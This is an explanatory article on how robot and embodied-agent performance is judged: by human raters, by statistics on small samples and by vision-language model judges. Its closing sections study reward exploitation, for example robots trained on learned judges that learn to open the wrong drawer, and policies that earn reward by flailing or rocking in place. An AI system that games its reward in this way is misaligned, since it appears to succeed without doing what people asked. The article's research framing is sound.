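On every task, the judges ranked both expert players highest and the random agent lowest. Careless answers would have made this order less clear, so the ranking suggests that the judges took care. The players' scores also give a reference point for the agents' scores. The best agent was still much further from the players than from the second-best agent.

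The draws are harder to interpret, since a judge may call a draw because both houses are good or because neither agent built a house. In 2021, 80% of answers were draws. The share fell in 2022. Milani and colleagues note that the agents had improved by then, but also that the change from contractors to Mechanical Turk might explain the drop. Workers who have to justify each answer may feel they ought to pick a winner.

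GoUp built its houses with a script of fixed sequences of moves for pillars, walls and doors, combined with learned detectors for things like flat ground, which the rules allowed. A task can be easy to script and still need human judges, because programming one acceptable house is much easier than programming a test that recognises every acceptable house.

### DeepMind's playroom

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used yes-or-no verdicts to judge agents that interact with people in a simulated playroom. One participant, the "setter", gives an instruction or asks a question, and the other, the "solver", responds. The first agents learned both roles from recordings of people, and DeepMind later also trained playroom agents on human feedback.

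*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) describes how people scored the early agents. To test a solver, the program replayed a human setter's words and movements from a recording the agent hadn't trained on, and the agent responded. Human raters then watched the episode and marked it as successful or not. To test a setter, the researchers paired it with a solver that did nothing. They collected on the order of 10,000 marked episodes per agent, and had raters mark recordings of people as a baseline. This was much faster than having people play with each agent, because the simulator could produce episodes in bulk and judging an episode takes less time than taking part in one.

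Live interaction is closer to an agent's intended use, but it is a poor way to measure performance. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022) points out that people's behaviour is complex and changes over time, partly in response to how well the agent performs. For example, someone who finds that an agent can't stack blocks may stop asking it to, which raises its success rate even though the agent hasn't improved.

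DeepMind's remedy was the Standardised Test Suite, a set of scenarios selected from recordings of two people interacting. In each scenario, every agent takes over from the same point, and human annotators later mark its continuation as a success or a failure. An agent's score is its share of successes. The paper reports that these scores agree well with people's judgements in live interactions and take less time to collect.

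A programmed test would have needed a rule for every request that a person in the playroom might make. With human annotators, the researchers only had to choose a fixed set of situations. The scores are also easier to use than BASALT's, because success rates on the same scenarios can be compared between old and new agents, provided that the annotators keep the same standard. But the person in each scenario is recorded, so an agent that asks which of two toys the speaker meant gets no reply. This makes the method a poor way to evaluate the clarifying questions that a household robot ought to ask.

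DeepMind also used human judges for SIMA, an agent that follows instructions in commercial video games. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024) describes a comparison in which experienced players of *No Man's Sky* carried out instructions ranging from "walk forward" to identifying new animals with a scanner. The judges didn't know they were watching people, and they passed only 60% of the attempts. The paper attributes this to difficult tasks and strict criteria, and adds that 100% may be out of reach because judges disagree about the more ambiguous tasks. An agent that scored 50% on these tasks would therefore be close to an experienced player, although its score would look poor without the human baseline.

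### How far judges agree

Judges can disagree widely. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how researchers test robot programs, cites a 2024 result by Wang and colleagues in which three users passed 80%, 63% and 41% of 30 generated simulated tasks. How reliable a robot looks on such a set therefore depends on which user judges it.

The three percentages alone don't show why the users differed. Suppose they passed 24, 19 and 12 of the 30 tasks. If they ranked the tasks identically and differed only in strictness, the strictest user's 12 passes would all be among the 19, and those among the 24. All three would then agree on 18 tasks, or 60%, made up of the 12 they all passed and the 6 they all failed. If their verdicts were unrelated, all three would agree on only about 25%. The remedy in the first case is to discuss the threshold for a pass. In the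 second, there is a serious problem with the instruction or the judging. Papers and other reports that include human verdicts should therefore list them task by task.

Plain agreement rates can mislead too. If two judges each pass 90% of attempts at random, they will agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa, the two-judge relative of the measure used for Housekeep, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

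Two such judges who agree on 84% of attempts have a kappa of 0.02/0.18, or about 0.11, hardly better than chance. Correcting for chance matters most when nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail.

Judges may disagree because they are careless or because their standards differ. These problems need different responses, and the easiest way to tell them apart is to show each judge some recordings twice. Suppose judges have fixed standards but slip with probability e each time. Their two answers to the same recording will then differ with probability 2e(1 − e). If 20% of the repeated answers differ, e is about 11%. Two judges with the same standard and the same rate of slips would also disagree on about 20% of recordings. The users who passed 80% and 41% of the tasks must have disagreed on at least 39% of them, so if their repeated answers had differed only 20% of the time, carelessness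 could not fully explain their disagreement.

Adding judges helps correct careless mistakes. If each judge is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time. When judges have different standards, a majority vote only reflects the most common one. That may be good enough for a product sold to thousands of households, but it doesn't show whether the robot did what a particular person wanted, such as putting their fork on the right.

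Filtering out bad answers can accidentally remove real differences between people. The BASALT organisers rejected answers based on the reasons workers gave, regardless of which agent they preferred, which mostly targets carelessness. Housekeep dropped the most unusual answers, which also removes those from people who sincerely keep their medicines in the kitchen.

Judges sometimes disagree because the instruction leaves unclear what counts as success. In *SceneSmith* (2026), a robot had to put a fruit on a plate, and the fruit landed on the plate's edge. A person counted this as a success, but a model acting as judge counted it as a failure. Asking them again would not show that either had been careless, because the instruction doesn't specify whether the edge counts. Someone has to decide that, preferably before seeing which robot benefits.

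### Thirty unfamiliar homes

Robot companies have begun to test their robots in homes that are new to them. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) calls the biggest challenge in robotics generalisation, or working out how to do even a simple task correctly in a new place or with new objects. In September 2026, Figure published a larger test of this kind for Helix 2.5, the model that controls its humanoid robot. Adcock (2026), Figure's chief executive, wrote that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and given the robot no new training for them.

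*Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (Park, 2026) gives Figure's criteria and results. The two columns of results compare policies that had the same training on each chore, but only one had first learned from Index, Figure's large dataset of human behaviour.

| Chore | Complete when | With Index | Without Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy the living room | all 13 to 15 scattered toys are in a basket | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
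| Fold towels | all four towels are folded and in a basket | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Make the bed | both pillows and both duvet corners are at the head, and the duvet is spread out | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
| All three | | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

Figure gave no partial credit. The robot had a minute for each toy and three minutes for each towel, and an attempt counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports that the evaluation was blind, which normally means that the scorers don't know which policy produced each attempt. This guards against favouritism between the two policies, though Figure still chose the chores and the criteria.

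The living room is the robot's lowest-scoring chore under all-or-nothing scoring partly because it has so many toys. If the robot handled each of 14 toys independently with the same chance of success, it would need a success rate of about 94% per toy to finish 40% of the time. The same calculation gives 89% per towel, so the robot may be more reliable with a single toy than with a single towel. Whether a family cares about the 94% or the 40% depends on whether it minds picking up the last toy.

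The criteria also reduce "tidy the living room" to something that judges can count. Figure obtained the toys beforehand, and any toy could go anywhere in the basket. Nobody had to know whether the children keep their building blocks apart from their stuffed animals, and the completion criterion covers only the toys. This was a sensible way to measure whether a physical skill carries over to new homes, but not whether the robot can tidy a room as its residents would like. Even on the easier question, Salvador considers 56% too low for everyday chores.

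### What small samples allow

A success rate from a few dozen attempts is only a rough estimate. If a robot succeeds in a share p of n attempts, the Wilson formula gives a 95% confidence interval for its true success rate:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 17 successes in 30 attempts, p is 57% and the interval runs from about 39% to 73%. If we repeated the experiment many times, intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate about 95% of the time. The result is compatible with a robot that fails most of the time and with one that succeeds almost three times in four. For rates near 50%, the margin is roughly 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many attempts. The margin is 18 percentage points for 30 attempts, 9 for 120 and 5 for 420.

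Comparing two robots is even harder. If one succeeds in 17 of 30 attempts and the other in 12 of 30, the difference is 17 percentage points, but its 95% interval runs from about −8 to 42, so the second robot could still be better.

By the same formula, Figure's 237 successes in 420 attempts give an interval of 52% to 61%. This assumes that the attempts are independent, and attempts in the same home aren't. A bed jammed against a wall will cause trouble every time. If a test has m attempts per home and ρ is the correlation between them, the attempts are worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones:

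effective attempts = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The 140 attempts at tidying toys come to about 4.7 per home. If they were independent, the interval around 40% would be 32% to 48%. With an illustrative correlation of 0.3 between attempts in the same home, they would give only as much information as about 67 independent attempts, and the interval would widen to 29% to 52%. If every attempt in a home always had the same outcome, there would be just 30 independent results, no matter how many attempts the robot made. Once a robot has made a few attempts in each home, adding a home improves the estimate more than adding an attempt. This doesn't undermine Figure's main comparison, because a gap between 8% and 56% in the same homes is far too large to be due to chance.

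These intervals are also calculated as if every verdict were correct. The pass rates from Wang and colleagues' three users differed by up to 39 points on 30 tasks, more than the 34 points between 39% and 73%. Adding tasks would have narrowed the interval around each user's pass rate but would not have reduced the differences between users.

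## Using vision-language models as judges

Watching the Minecraft recordings from 2022 would have taken people up to about 630 hours. A vision-language model, which takes images or video with text and answers in text, can judge a recording in under a second. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) puts the computing cost of such a judge at about $0.19 per thousand robot attempts, not counting video preparation. At that price, a developer can judge every attempt instead of a sample, if the verdicts are accurate enough to use.

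### How an answer becomes a number

RoboJev's judge receives the instruction, ten frames spaced evenly through the attempt and the last frame from any other camera. It then estimates whether the robot had completed the instruction by the end. A language model computes a score for every word it could write next, and RoboJev uses two of these scores, z₁ for "true" and z₀ for "false". Leaving out two constants that shift the scores, the probability of success is

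p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(z₁ − z₀)/T))

Chen set T to 0.9 by fitting the probabilities to attempts with known outcomes. If z₁ is 2 and z₀ is 0.5, p is about 0.84. The verdict is then "done" with a threshold of 0.5 but "not done" with a threshold of 0.9.

Other judges give a grade from 1 to 5, estimate how much of the task is complete at each frame, or choose the better of two recordings. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, sort 114 methods by what each one measures, because numbers that look alike can mean different things. Suppose a robot lays five of the six items on the table for two and then stops. A good progress judge should return about 0.83, and a good success judge a probability near 0. Someone who mistakes the 0.83 for an 83% chance of success will accept the unfinished table.

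### From matching captions to answering questions

Many early judges of this kind used CLIP, a model that converts images and sentences into lists of numbers, so that a picture and its caption get similar lists. These judges measured how closely the camera image matched a description of the goal, rather than answering questions about the image. They used this similarity as a reward, or counted anything above a cutoff as a success. But there is no natural cutoff, and a picture of a fork beside a plate may match "the fork is left of the plate" almost as well as "the fork is right of the plate".

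SuccessVQA (2023) used people's verdicts to train Flamingo, an existing vision-language model, to answer questions about whether a video showed the task accomplished. *Vision-Language Models for Robot Success Detection* (2024) took the same approach with an open model, MiniGPT-4. A handful of runs from the test setting were enough to train an accurate judge, but what it learned in one environment was hard to transfer to another.

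A judge that works in many places needs training examples from many robots, including failed attempts. Most robot datasets contain few failures because people record successful demonstrations to teach robots. A judge trained only on successful demonstrations could label every attempt a success and make no errors in training.

### Making failures by changing the instruction

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) created examples of failure and partial success by pairing videos of successful robot demonstrations with new instructions. They took at most 1,200 demonstrations from each dataset in Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million, and gave each one the top grade of 5. A vision-language model then described each video in detail, and language models proposed other instructions that the same video would satisfy only partly or not at all. A final check discarded examples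 whose instruction or grade didn't fit the video.

In one example, a video shows a robot putting a pepper in a pot on the stove. If the instruction is changed to putting the pepper on the shelf, the video earns partial credit because the robot did move the pepper. If the instruction is changed to cleaning the pot, the video earns no credit.

Lee and colleagues also cut successful videos short, so that the robot seems to stop early. They added runs from RoboArena, a project in which people score robot policies on real tasks. This gave 54,135 examples in all: 45,072 for training, 6,232 for validation and 2,831 for testing. People checked every test example. The grades follow a fixed rubric:

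1. nothing relevant to the instruction has changed
2. there is a small but insufficient change
3. there is good progress, but the result violates major or multiple requirements
4. the result misses a single minor requirement
5. the result meets every requirement

The researchers trained two versions of the open model Qwen3-VL, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and compared them with 20 other models. They scored each judge by how far its grades were, on average, from the correct ones, so lower scores are better.

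| Judge | Whole benchmark | RoboArena runs only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B without this training | 0.892 | 0.847 |

Without the artificial failures, the 4B model's overall error rose from 0.845 to 1.450. On the RoboArena runs, where failures happened naturally, leaving out the artificial ones made almost no difference (0.797 against 0.806). Lee and colleagues conclude that the artificial failures help a judge generalise to many robots and scenes. They may also help because most of the benchmark contains failures made in the same way.

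Under this measure, confusing a 4 with a 5 adds as much error as confusing a 1 with a 2, but only the first mistake changes whether the robot is judged to have carried out the instruction.

Lee and colleagues let a policy practise two tasks that were new to it on a real robot arm, with a different judge supplying the reward each time. Each figure comes from 20 attempts.

| Source of the reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
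|---|---|---|
| None (before practice) | 5% | 10% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

With such a small sample, the gap between the person and RoboReward could be due to chance, but the gap between 10% and 50% on the monkey task probably isn't. So the choice of judge mattered even for a simple task.

### Learning from comparisons between runs

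It is hard to say how much progress a failed run represents. In a demonstration that takes T frames, developers can label frame t with progress t/T. If a robot drops a cup, picks it up and drops it again, there is no such simple formula. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, avoid the problem by also training their model to choose the better of two runs. Their dataset has more than a million runs, from 21 kinds of robot and from people, and they build the pairs in three ways:

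- For the same instruction, a demonstration ranks above a failed attempt, and a run with a higher progress score above one with a lower score.
- For two runs with different instructions, the program picks one of the instructions, and the run that belongs to it ranks higher.
- A clip that plays forwards ranks above a version that plays partly or wholly in reverse, which looks as if the robot is undoing its work.

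These comparisons need no new human labels. The model receives eight frames from each run, regardless of length, so it can't simply pick the longer run. Training minimises the sum of a preference loss, a per-frame progress loss and a per-frame success loss.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues then tested how well Robometer ranks runs in unfamiliar scenes, using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Robometer scored 0.64 and RoboReward 4B scored 0.50. If there were no ties, Robometer ordered 82% of pairs correctly and RoboReward 75%. Robometer scored 0.55 when trained on RoboReward's data, so both its method and its larger dataset seem to have helped.

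A reversed video is an imperfect substitute for a real setback. In reverse, a toy rises out of the basket and returns to the gripper, whereas a robot that loses a toy usually drops it. The progress labels also rise steadily with time in every demonstration, so a model can do well in training just by estimating how long the robot has been working.

### How RRM-Bench-1K separates progress from its usual signs

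In a successful demonstration, the robot moves and time passes as the task advances, so a judge that tracks only motion or elapsed time could look accurate. Liang, Lin and colleagues therefore built RRM-Bench-1K, released in November 2026, around real runs in which the robot moves or time passes without the task advancing.

The recordings come from RoboChallenge, a platform that runs learned policies on real robots. The researchers drew 1,500 of its 44,461 finished runs. Annotators then selected and labelled the useful ones, producing 1,117 videos of 52 tasks on five kinds of robot, with up to three cameras per run.

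Each task first had written rules for what earns the robot credit and when it loses that credit. For example, the robot loses credit for putting a book on a shelf if the book falls off, but it keeps credit for some required actions after it moves on. Annotators then marked the time of every completion, failed attempt and loss, and a program converted these marks into a score that rises and falls during the run. The annotators also labelled whether each video shows enough evidence to judge the task. They found enough in 715 videos, only part of it in 374 and too little in 28.

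Four groups of videos test different confusions.

| Test | What the judge must tell apart | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action–Effect | a motion and its result | the robot wipes the table with an empty gripper |
| Semantic/Ordered Constraint | right and wrong objects, places or order | the robot puts a product in the wrong basket |
| Persistence/Reversal | results that last and results that are undone | the robot shelves books, then sweeps the shelf off the table |
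| Visibility | what happened and what the camera shows | a wrist camera misses the moment of placement |

The 27 judges are 19 specialised ones, seven general-purpose models and Jev 1.14, which returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers. The researchers prompted the general-purpose models in two ways. In the "sequence" version, the model receives one frame per second in order and gives each a completion score from 0 to 100. In the "pair" version, it receives two frames taken a second apart and decides whether the later one is closer to or further from the goal.

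### Good at choosing a run, poor at noticing a setback

For the 28 tasks in which some runs were more complete than others, the table shows how often the run with the highest final score was the most complete. It also shows how often 34 failed runs from the Action–Effect and Constraint tests scored at least as high as a typical success. The last two columns cover falls, which are one-second steps in which the robot lost progress. The GPT models answered in the sequence version.

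| Judge | Picked the most complete run | Failed runs scored like successes | Falls detected | Reported falls that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 85% | 6% | 24% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82% | 9% | 13% | 68% |
| Flora-Rewarder | 75% | 3% | 47% | 17% |
| TOPReward | 38% | 56% | 50% | 11% |

A random choice would pick the most complete run 44% of the time. With only 28 tasks, the 95% interval for GPT-6.1 Sol is about 68% to 94%, so the order of the top three could easily change, but it is much more certain that they beat chance.

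The final scores are also good for filtering runs. All of the runs in Robometer's highest-scoring tenth were complete, compared with 47% of a random selection. In RoboReward's highest-scoring tenth, 93% were complete, even though RoboReward detected only 4% of falls. This is possible because a finished table looks very different from an untouched one, while a setback may change only a small part of the picture.

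No judge detected falls reliably. About 1,700 of the roughly 17,400 steps in which the task state changed were falls. In the pair version, GPT-6.1 Sol detected about 600 of them but also reported about 1,250 falls that hadn't happened. In the sequence version, it detected about 415 and gave about 150 false alarms. Anyone using these judges to stop a robot as soon as it goes wrong would have to accept many missed setbacks or many needless interruptions.

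Wrong placements were especially hard to detect. In the sequence version, the general-purpose models detected at most 6% of the falls that followed a wrong placement, and in the pair version they detected between 4% and 35%. They did much better with dropped objects. Liang, Lin and colleagues explain that a drop looks like a setback, while a wrong placement looks like progress unless the judge checks the destination against the instruction. When a robot released a product into the wrong basket, Claude Opus 5.5's score kept rising to full completion. The benchmark has only 54 falls of this kind, so the percentages are uncertain, but none of the general-purpose models did well.

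Judges responded better when the robot undid something it had finished. In the bookshelf run, scores from five of the nine judges shown fell to 0.05 or below when the shelf tipped over, but two others ended with higher scores than before the accident. Robometer detected 55% of all cases in which the robot undid finished work, though these came from only seven runs.

A common test of progress judges, the correlation between a judge's score and elapsed time in successful runs, would miss these problems. A clock gets a perfect 1.000 on this test without using the video. RoboReward scored 0.807, fourth among the specialised judges, despite missing nearly every fall.

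### When the camera misses the result

Hiding the decisive part of the scene made 24 of 26 judges less accurate. In 22 videos where the camera showed nothing of the task, six of the seven general-purpose models still reported progress in 55% to 99% of the steps in the pair version. Liang, Lin and colleagues conclude that none of the interfaces they tested can report that the view is insufficient.

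This is partly due to the prompts. The pair prompt requires the model to choose a direction even when the evidence is ambiguous, and offers no other answer. GPT-6.1 Sol might still recognise a blocked view if it were allowed to answer "can't tell", so a builder needs to provide that answer and then check whether the model uses it.

Adding cameras can address the problem more directly. In the pair version, giving GPT-6.1 Sol all three views of runs filmed with three synchronised cameras raised its F1 score for falls from 0.35 to 0.51. F1 is high only when a judge detects most falls and gives few false alarms.

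### Choosing a threshold

In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a small vision-language model to select successful runs as training data for a robot. They checked its plain yes-or-no answers against human labels for 40 runs.

| | Model answered "success" | Model answered "failure" |
|---|---|---|
| Person labelled it a success | 15 | 7 |
| Person labelled it a failure | 8 | 10 |

The model misjudged 15 of the 40 runs, but the success rate calculated from its judgments was 57.5%, close to the true 55%, because its 8 false positives and 7 false negatives nearly cancelled out. These errors would not cancel out for a much better or worse robot. If the model still accepted 15 in 22 successes and 8 in 18 failures, a robot that succeeded 90% of the time would score 66% and one that succeeded 10% of the time would score 47%, reducing a real difference of 80 percentage points to 19.

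Guo and colleagues then counted a run as a success only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. They report that this substantially reduced false positives. A stricter threshold usually rejects some real successes too. Suppose it removed six of the eight false positives and three of the 15 correct acceptances. The share of accepted runs that succeeded would rise from 65% to 86%, which is good for selecting training examples. But the measured success rate would drop to 35%, so the threshold would be a poor choice for reporting how well the robot works.

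The best threshold depends on the cost of each mistake. If a false positive costs F and a false negative costs N, accepting a run has an average cost of (1 − p)F and rejecting it has an average cost of pN. The judge should therefore accept when

p > F ÷ (F + N)

If a false positive is four times as costly as a false negative, the threshold is 0.8.

This rule assumes that runs with a stated probability of 80% succeed about 80% of the time. Chen found that RoboJev's probabilities differed from the actual success rates by about 3 percentage points on average for a familiar type of robot, but by about 15 points in unfamiliar labs. A threshold chosen in one kitchen may therefore be too lenient or strict in another, so someone should check it against a sample of human verdicts from the new kitchen.

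### How accuracy changes in new settings

RoboJev's balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures it judged correctly, also fell in the unfamiliar labs, from 95.2% to 78.2%. Its extra robot training had helped with a familiar robot, but the model it was built from scored 79.4% in these labs without that training, so the training gave no measurable benefit there.

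*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 judges on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. About three quarters of the failures happened naturally. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would give 0.50. The judges did well when seeing which object had moved was enough to determine success. On assembly tasks, where success depends on whether two parts are in contact, none exceeded 0.60. Cropping the images to the part that shows the outcome raised the best judge's score by about two percentage points.

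RoboReward 8B scored 0.62 on FailBench, below five of the six general-purpose models, although it ranked first on its own benchmark. Training on one collection of failures evidently doesn't guarantee good results on another. Navasardyan and colleagues also found that judges tended to output "success" when the evidence was ambiguous, and that more reasoning didn't correct this.

The general-purpose models in FailBench are older than those in RRM-Bench-1K, so 0.77 probably understates what the best current models can do. In Chen's tests, GPT-6 Astra, using only four frames per attempt, had a balanced accuracy of 93.3% on one type of robot.

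### What carries over to "clean the room"

Most of these tests use short tasks. Half of the RRM-Bench-1K videos gave the judge 15 frames or fewer when sampled at one frame per second. *FAER* notes that earlier work concentrated on small manipulation errors, such as a grasp 3 cm off target, and neglected failures in longer tasks, such as dropping an object while cleaning a room.

A judge that sees a fixed number of frames is more likely to miss something important in a longer task. If cleaning the room takes half an hour and the judge receives ten evenly spaced frames, the frames are 200 seconds apart. If the robot spends five seconds dropping a phone down the rubbish chute, there is only a 2.5% chance that a frame captures it, and the last frame still shows a clear floor.

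Evidence of this problem comes from agents that operate computers. *OSReward* (2026) found that judges' accuracy fell from 76% to 57% on tasks longer than 16 steps, while the false-positive rate rose from 20% to 37%. The judges saw only the last five screenshots, which weren't enough to confirm that the agent had completed a long task. The figures may differ for robots, but a judge that sees only the end of a recording has the same difficulty.

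One approach is to divide an instruction such as "clean the room" into separate conditions and give the judge the most useful video frames for each. But the chance of at least one error grows with the number of conditions. If the judge correctly accepts each of 12 satisfied conditions 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will accept all 12 in a properly cleaned room only 54% of the time. Someone would need to recheck the rejected conditions.

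The tests also over-represent cases with a clear answer. Lee and colleagues discarded ambiguous examples, and Navasardyan and colleagues replaced those they found when they inspected a quarter of their benchmark. Chen collected 200 videos from public robot datasets, but the person who labelled them couldn't determine the outcome in 65, so RoboJev's 93.3% accuracy applies only to the other 135. Nearly clean rooms will produce many more borderline cases, and a judge's accuracy on clear cases is weak evidence of how well it will judge those.

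Even a perfect score on such a benchmark would only show agreement with its rubric. RoboReward's rubric gives a 4 for missing a "minor" requirement and a 3 for violating a major one. Which side the fork goes on may be minor to most people but major to a left-handed guest. If the prompt is only "set the table", the judge will probably apply the most common standard in its training data. As the Housekeep survey showed, even a judge that predicted the majority perfectly would often disagree with a particular person.

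The prompt can state that person's standard, but the judge may ignore it. Liang, Lin and colleagues compared 322 pairs of scores at moments when the robot had finished a narrow instruction but not the full task. The general-purpose models gave the narrow instruction a higher score in 68% to 90% of cases, as they should. Four versions of a specialised judge called Robo-Dopamine did so in only 29% to 38%. *GridWM-Judge* reports that models' verdicts in simple grid worlds can also flip when the same request is phrased differently.

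A builder can test for both problems by changing the instruction and keeping the picture, much as RoboReward does. For example, the builder can show the judge a photograph of a table with both forks on the left and ask whether it suits a family that wants forks on the left, then ask about a family that wants them on the right. The verdict should change between these two questions, but not if the first is merely reworded. For "clean", the builder can use photographs with five, ten and twenty crumbs and state different limits. If the person can't state a limit, they can give their own verdict on a few dozen photographs. The builder can then give the judge half of these, with the person's verdicts, as examples and test it on the rest to see how closely it follows that person's standard.

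## Training a robot against an imperfect judge

A judge that agrees with a person about a few dozen photographs of crumbs may still be a poor source of reward, because those photographs weren't designed to mislead it. In training, a robot tries thousands of behaviours and does more of whatever scores well, including some behaviours that score well only because the judge is wrong about them. Reward exploitation is behaviour that scores well with a judge or test without doing what the instruction asked. It requires no bad intent, because the training procedure uses only the score.

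Wan and colleagues distinguish between using a judge to evaluate a robot's runs and using it to supply the reward in training. When a judge filters recorded runs or ranks finished policies, its average accuracy matters most, because nothing has steered those runs towards its mistakes. When it supplies the reward, one rare mistake can ruin the result. If a judge wrongly accepts an odd behaviour that occurs in one run in 1,000, its accuracy as a filter falls by only 0.1 percentage points, but training on its rewards could make that behaviour the robot's main habit. Liang and colleagues found in RRM-Bench-1K that judges choose well among finished runs but miss setbacks. They would try a judge on selection and on small, controlled updates before using it for full training.

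### How many accepted runs are real successes

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of successful runs (its recall) and 10% of failed ones (its false-positive rate). If the policy succeeds in a share p of its runs, the share of accepted runs that really succeeded is

0.9p ÷ (0.9p + 0.1(1 − p))

| Policy's success rate | Successes accepted per 1,000 runs | Failures accepted per 1,000 runs | Accepted runs that succeeded |
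|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 60% | 540 | 40 | 93% |

The judge classifies 90% of runs correctly in every row, yet when the policy succeeds 10% of the time, half of the rewards go to failed runs. A builder who tests the judge on a competent robot, and finds that 93% of accepted runs are good, will trust its rewards far too much when training a robot that still fails most of the time.

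Random mistakes by the judge would mostly just slow the robot's learning. With these error rates, a policy that succeeds with probability p earns an average reward of 0.1 + 0.8p, which is still highest for a policy that always succeeds. Mistakes that all favour one kind of behaviour are more dangerous.

Suppose 45 of the 900 failures by the policy with a 10% success rate involve the wrong object. The judge accepts all 45, along with 45 of the other 855, so its false-positive rate is still 10%. Training then raises the success rate to 60%, but half of the remaining 400 failures involve the wrong object. The unchanged judge accepts about 210 of the 400, which raises its false-positive rate to 53%, and only 72% of the runs it accepts are successes.

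### Opening the wrong drawer

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) observed something very similar in *CriticHack*. A simulated robot arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm, with the upper drawer already partly open. They counted a run as a wrong-object failure if the robot failed the task and pulled the upper drawer out by more than a further 20 mm.

The initial policy succeeded in 17.2% of runs and had a wrong-object failure in 14.1%. Luo and colleagues trained copies of it on different rewards, with 5,040 attempts per copy, and tested each copy from the same 512 starting points. They also ran some of the policies on a real robot arm, with 120 attempts per row of the table.

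| Source of the reward | Success, simulated | Wrong object, simulated | Success, real arm | Wrong object, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 points | +11.6 points | not tried | not tried |
| Simulator's own measure of the middle drawer | +13.9 points | +1.6 points | 20.0% | 10.0% |

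The 1.6 points could be chance, so training on the true measure raised success alone. Training on either learned judge raised both.

Developers usually rely on two checks, and this result passed both. The success rate went up, and the judge appeared accurate. Before training, a randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time under Robometer. But it outscored a wrong-object failure only 54% of the time, which is little better than a coin toss. The overall figure hid this because only 72 of the 424 failures involved the wrong drawer:

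0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 ≈ 0.85

In most of the other failures, the robot achieved very little, and any reasonable judge would score those low.

The same low-scoring failures explain why both outcomes grew. Training of this kind usually includes a penalty for moving away from the initial policy. In the ideal result, each run's frequency changes according to

new frequency ∝ old frequency × exp(score ÷ β)

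where a smaller β means that training pushes harder towards high scores. Robometer gave successes an average of 0.64 and wrong-object failures 0.61, while the average over all runs was 0.32. This implies about 0.18 for the remaining failures. If every run had the average score for its kind, then with β = 0.5 successes would rise from 17% to 30% of runs, and wrong-object failures from 14% to 23%. The other failures would fall from 69% to 47%. The wrong drawer doesn't have to outscore the right one. It only has to outscore the runs it replaces.

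Harder training can then undo the gain in success. In runs from a second initial policy, Robometer scored wrong-object failures higher on average than successes. Among nearly 21,000 runs in that part of the study, the robot opened the wrong drawer in 13 of the 16 highest-scoring ones. Success fell in both attempts at a more restricted kind of training that concentrated on the highest-scoring behaviour.

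Luo and colleagues also used the rule to predict, before any training, which of three layouts would fail in another task. The robot had to stack a red cube on a block, with a second cube nearby as a decoy. Wrong-cube stacks rose from 20% to 69% in the layout they predicted would fail, and fell from 18% to zero in the other two. This is much stronger evidence for the explanation than fitting it to the results afterwards would be, though two tasks are still a small sample of what robots do.

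### Scores for work that people reject

A robot can earn undeserved credit in ways other than using the wrong object. In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) compared three robot reward models with people's rankings of real robot runs. The models ordered 72% to 77% of pairs of runs the same way people did for picking up and placing objects, but only 52% to 62% for using tools. Guessing would give 50%.

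In one of Tian and colleagues' videos, the robot has to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hits the bowl, but all three models keep raising the reward. In another, nuts spill outside the plate while two of the models keep rewarding the pour. The researchers did not train any policies on these scores, so their results show that a policy could exploit these errors, not that one did.

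Hand-written rewards have the same weakness. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) introduces BIRD, a benchmark for systems in which a language model writes a reward function and revises it based on how a policy trained on it behaves. The benchmark scores the result with the simulated environment's own reward function, called the reference reward. Two of the researchers also watched recordings and rated whether each policy had completed the task and done so naturally.

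For a simulated humanoid that had to walk or crawl, nine of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward. The raters found all nine unnatural, and the paper describes frantic flailing. However, 70 of 73 naturalness ratings across the humanoid tasks were zero, so low-scoring policies looked unnatural too. The nine therefore show that a policy could score well without moving naturally, but not that optimizing for the reward made the movement worse. Two scripted policies are clearer evidence. They earned similar rewards, one by hopping while facing backwards and the other by rocking in place, which few people would call walking.

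The correlation between people's ratings of completion and the benchmark scores depended on the type of task:

| Tasks | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Meta-World (a robot arm pressing buttons, moving objects) | 0.78 |
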